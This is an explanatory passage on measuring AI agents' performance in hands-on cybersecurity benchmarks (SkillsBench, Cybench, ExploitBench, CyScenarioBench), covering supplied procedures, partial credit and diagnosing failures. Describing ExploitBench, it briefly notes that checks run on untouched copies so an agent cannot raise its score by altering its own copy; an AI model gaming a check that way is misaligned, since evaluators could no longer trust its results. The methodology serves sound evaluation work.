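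Testers also have to make sure the task is possible. In *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 87 tasks in eight fields, every task comes with a reference solution that must pass the automatic check. Each run starts in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files and software, so one run can't affect the next. It would also make sense to run the check before the agent starts, because a check that an untouched server passes can't show whether the agent did the task.

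An agent with a manual or web access can look up what it doesn't know, so the choice of tools affects what the result means. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) compared agents with and without web search on 40 capture-the-flag exercises, counting the best of three attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven exercises without search and eight with it, while GPT-4o solved seven without search and six with it. These differences are too small to show whether looking things up helped or hurt.

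### Supplying steps in a hands-on test

*SkillsBench* combines the two approaches by running each task with and without a written procedure, called a skill. Each procedure covers a class of tasks and doesn't give the solution to any particular one. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the procedures raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the seven cybersecurity tasks, the rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4%.

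The 19-point gain is an average over only seven tasks. On one intrusion-detection task, success rose from zero to 81.5%. If that task is one of the seven, it accounts for almost 12 of the 19 points, and the other six gained only about 8 points on average. Procedures also lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, for instance by prescribing a needlessly heavy method or replacing a better one the agent would otherwise have used.

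The gains may not come only from knowledge of the steps, because the skills can also include facts and ready-made scripts. The researchers acknowledge they still need a comparison with irrelevant text of the same length. They did test having agents write their own procedures before starting. This lowered success by 8 to 12 points on the three combinations they tried, while the expert procedures raised it by 18 to 25. Text that merely looks like a procedure is therefore not enough to improve success. But some agents never found the procedures they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task, so the drop doesn't measure how well the models knew the steps.

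### Partial credit

Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that only forgot to reload Nginx gets the same result as one that never found Certbot. To give partial credit, Zhang and colleagues divided Cybench exercises into subtasks. Each subtask is a question with a short answer, and the answer to the last one is the hidden string. For the certificate, the questions might be when the current certificate expires, which file Nginx reads, and which certificate visitors receive after the repair.

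Cybench reports three measures: whether the agent solves the exercise without guidance, whether it reaches the final answer when given the subtasks in order, and what share of the subtasks it answers. The ranking depends on the measure. Of the eight models tested, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most exercises without guidance, but OpenAI's o1-preview answered the largest share of the subtasks, 46.8%.

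Guiding a model is a little like giving it the steps, because the questions show what to look for and in what order. With guidance, Llama 3.1 405B solved six exercises instead of three, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one fewer than it did without guidance. The models had a single attempt at each exercise, so changes this small could easily be due to chance.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) scores agents on 16 levels in five tiers, from reaching the flawed part of a program to taking full control. A program checks each level on untouched copies of the software, so an agent can't improve its score by altering its own copy. In May 2026, publicly available models routinely reached the lower levels but almost never the top. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on one version of the test, which shows how quickly such results can become outdated.

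Partial credit shows roughly where an agent stopped, but it can mislead. An agent may answer four of five questions and still fail to replace the site's expired certificate. It can also skip a milestone and succeed. In an example from Cybench, GPT-4o missed the second of five subtasks but answered the rest, including the last. In ExploitBench, an agent keeps credit for a level even if its later attempts don't reach it again, so a high score may combine results from several attempts.

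Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests single tasks, sequences of tasks, and whole simulated operations. Irregular reports that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail to put them together. One can check this for a particular model by comparing its score on a sequence with the score its single-task results predict. If the model completes each of four tasks 90% of the time, and the tasks are independent, it should complete all four about 66% of the time. A score of 30% would suggest that it has trouble connecting them.

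### Finding the cause of a failure

An agent that leaves the old certificate in place may not know about the reload, or it may have planned badly, mishandled its tools, or refused the task. Refusals are the easiest to identify if the testers record them separately. In Cybench, only two Claude models refused on ethical grounds after the researchers told the agents that they were security experts doing an exercise.

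Problems with tools can look like a lack of ability. In Cybench, o1-preview at first often returned empty replies because its output limit was too low, so the researchers raised the limit. In *SkillsBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 61% of the tasks in one agent program and 53% in another with the same written procedures.

A closed-book question about the same task helps to separate missing knowledge from the other causes. After the agent fails, the tester can ask the model, in a new conversation, why visitors still get the old certificate after a successful renewal and how to fix it. The tester can then narrow the cause further by repeating the hands-on task with the steps supplied and comparing the two results.

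| Closed-book answer | New run with the steps supplied | Likely cause of the original failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Succeeds | The model didn't know the step |
| Right | Succeeds | The model knew the step but didn't think of it or plan for it |
| Right | Fails | The agent mishandled its tools, made a mistake along the way, or had a faulty set-up |
| Wrong | Fails | The model didn't know the step, and something else went wrong too |

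The closed-book question shouldn't offer options, because they could reveal the step. It should cover every detail the task requires, such as the name of a setting. Several runs of each kind are necessary, since an agent that failed once might succeed the next time without help.

Testers should ask closed-book questions about the tasks the agent completed as well as those it failed. If the model answers 70% of the questions correctly for both groups, missing knowledge probably doesn't explain why it failed some tasks and completed others. If it answers 90% correctly for the completed tasks and 40% for the failed ones, missing knowledge is a much more likely cause, although harder tasks may also come with harder questions. The agent will also complete some tasks despite answering their closed-book questions incorrectly. It may have found what it needed in the manual or an error message, which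 a written test would not reveal.
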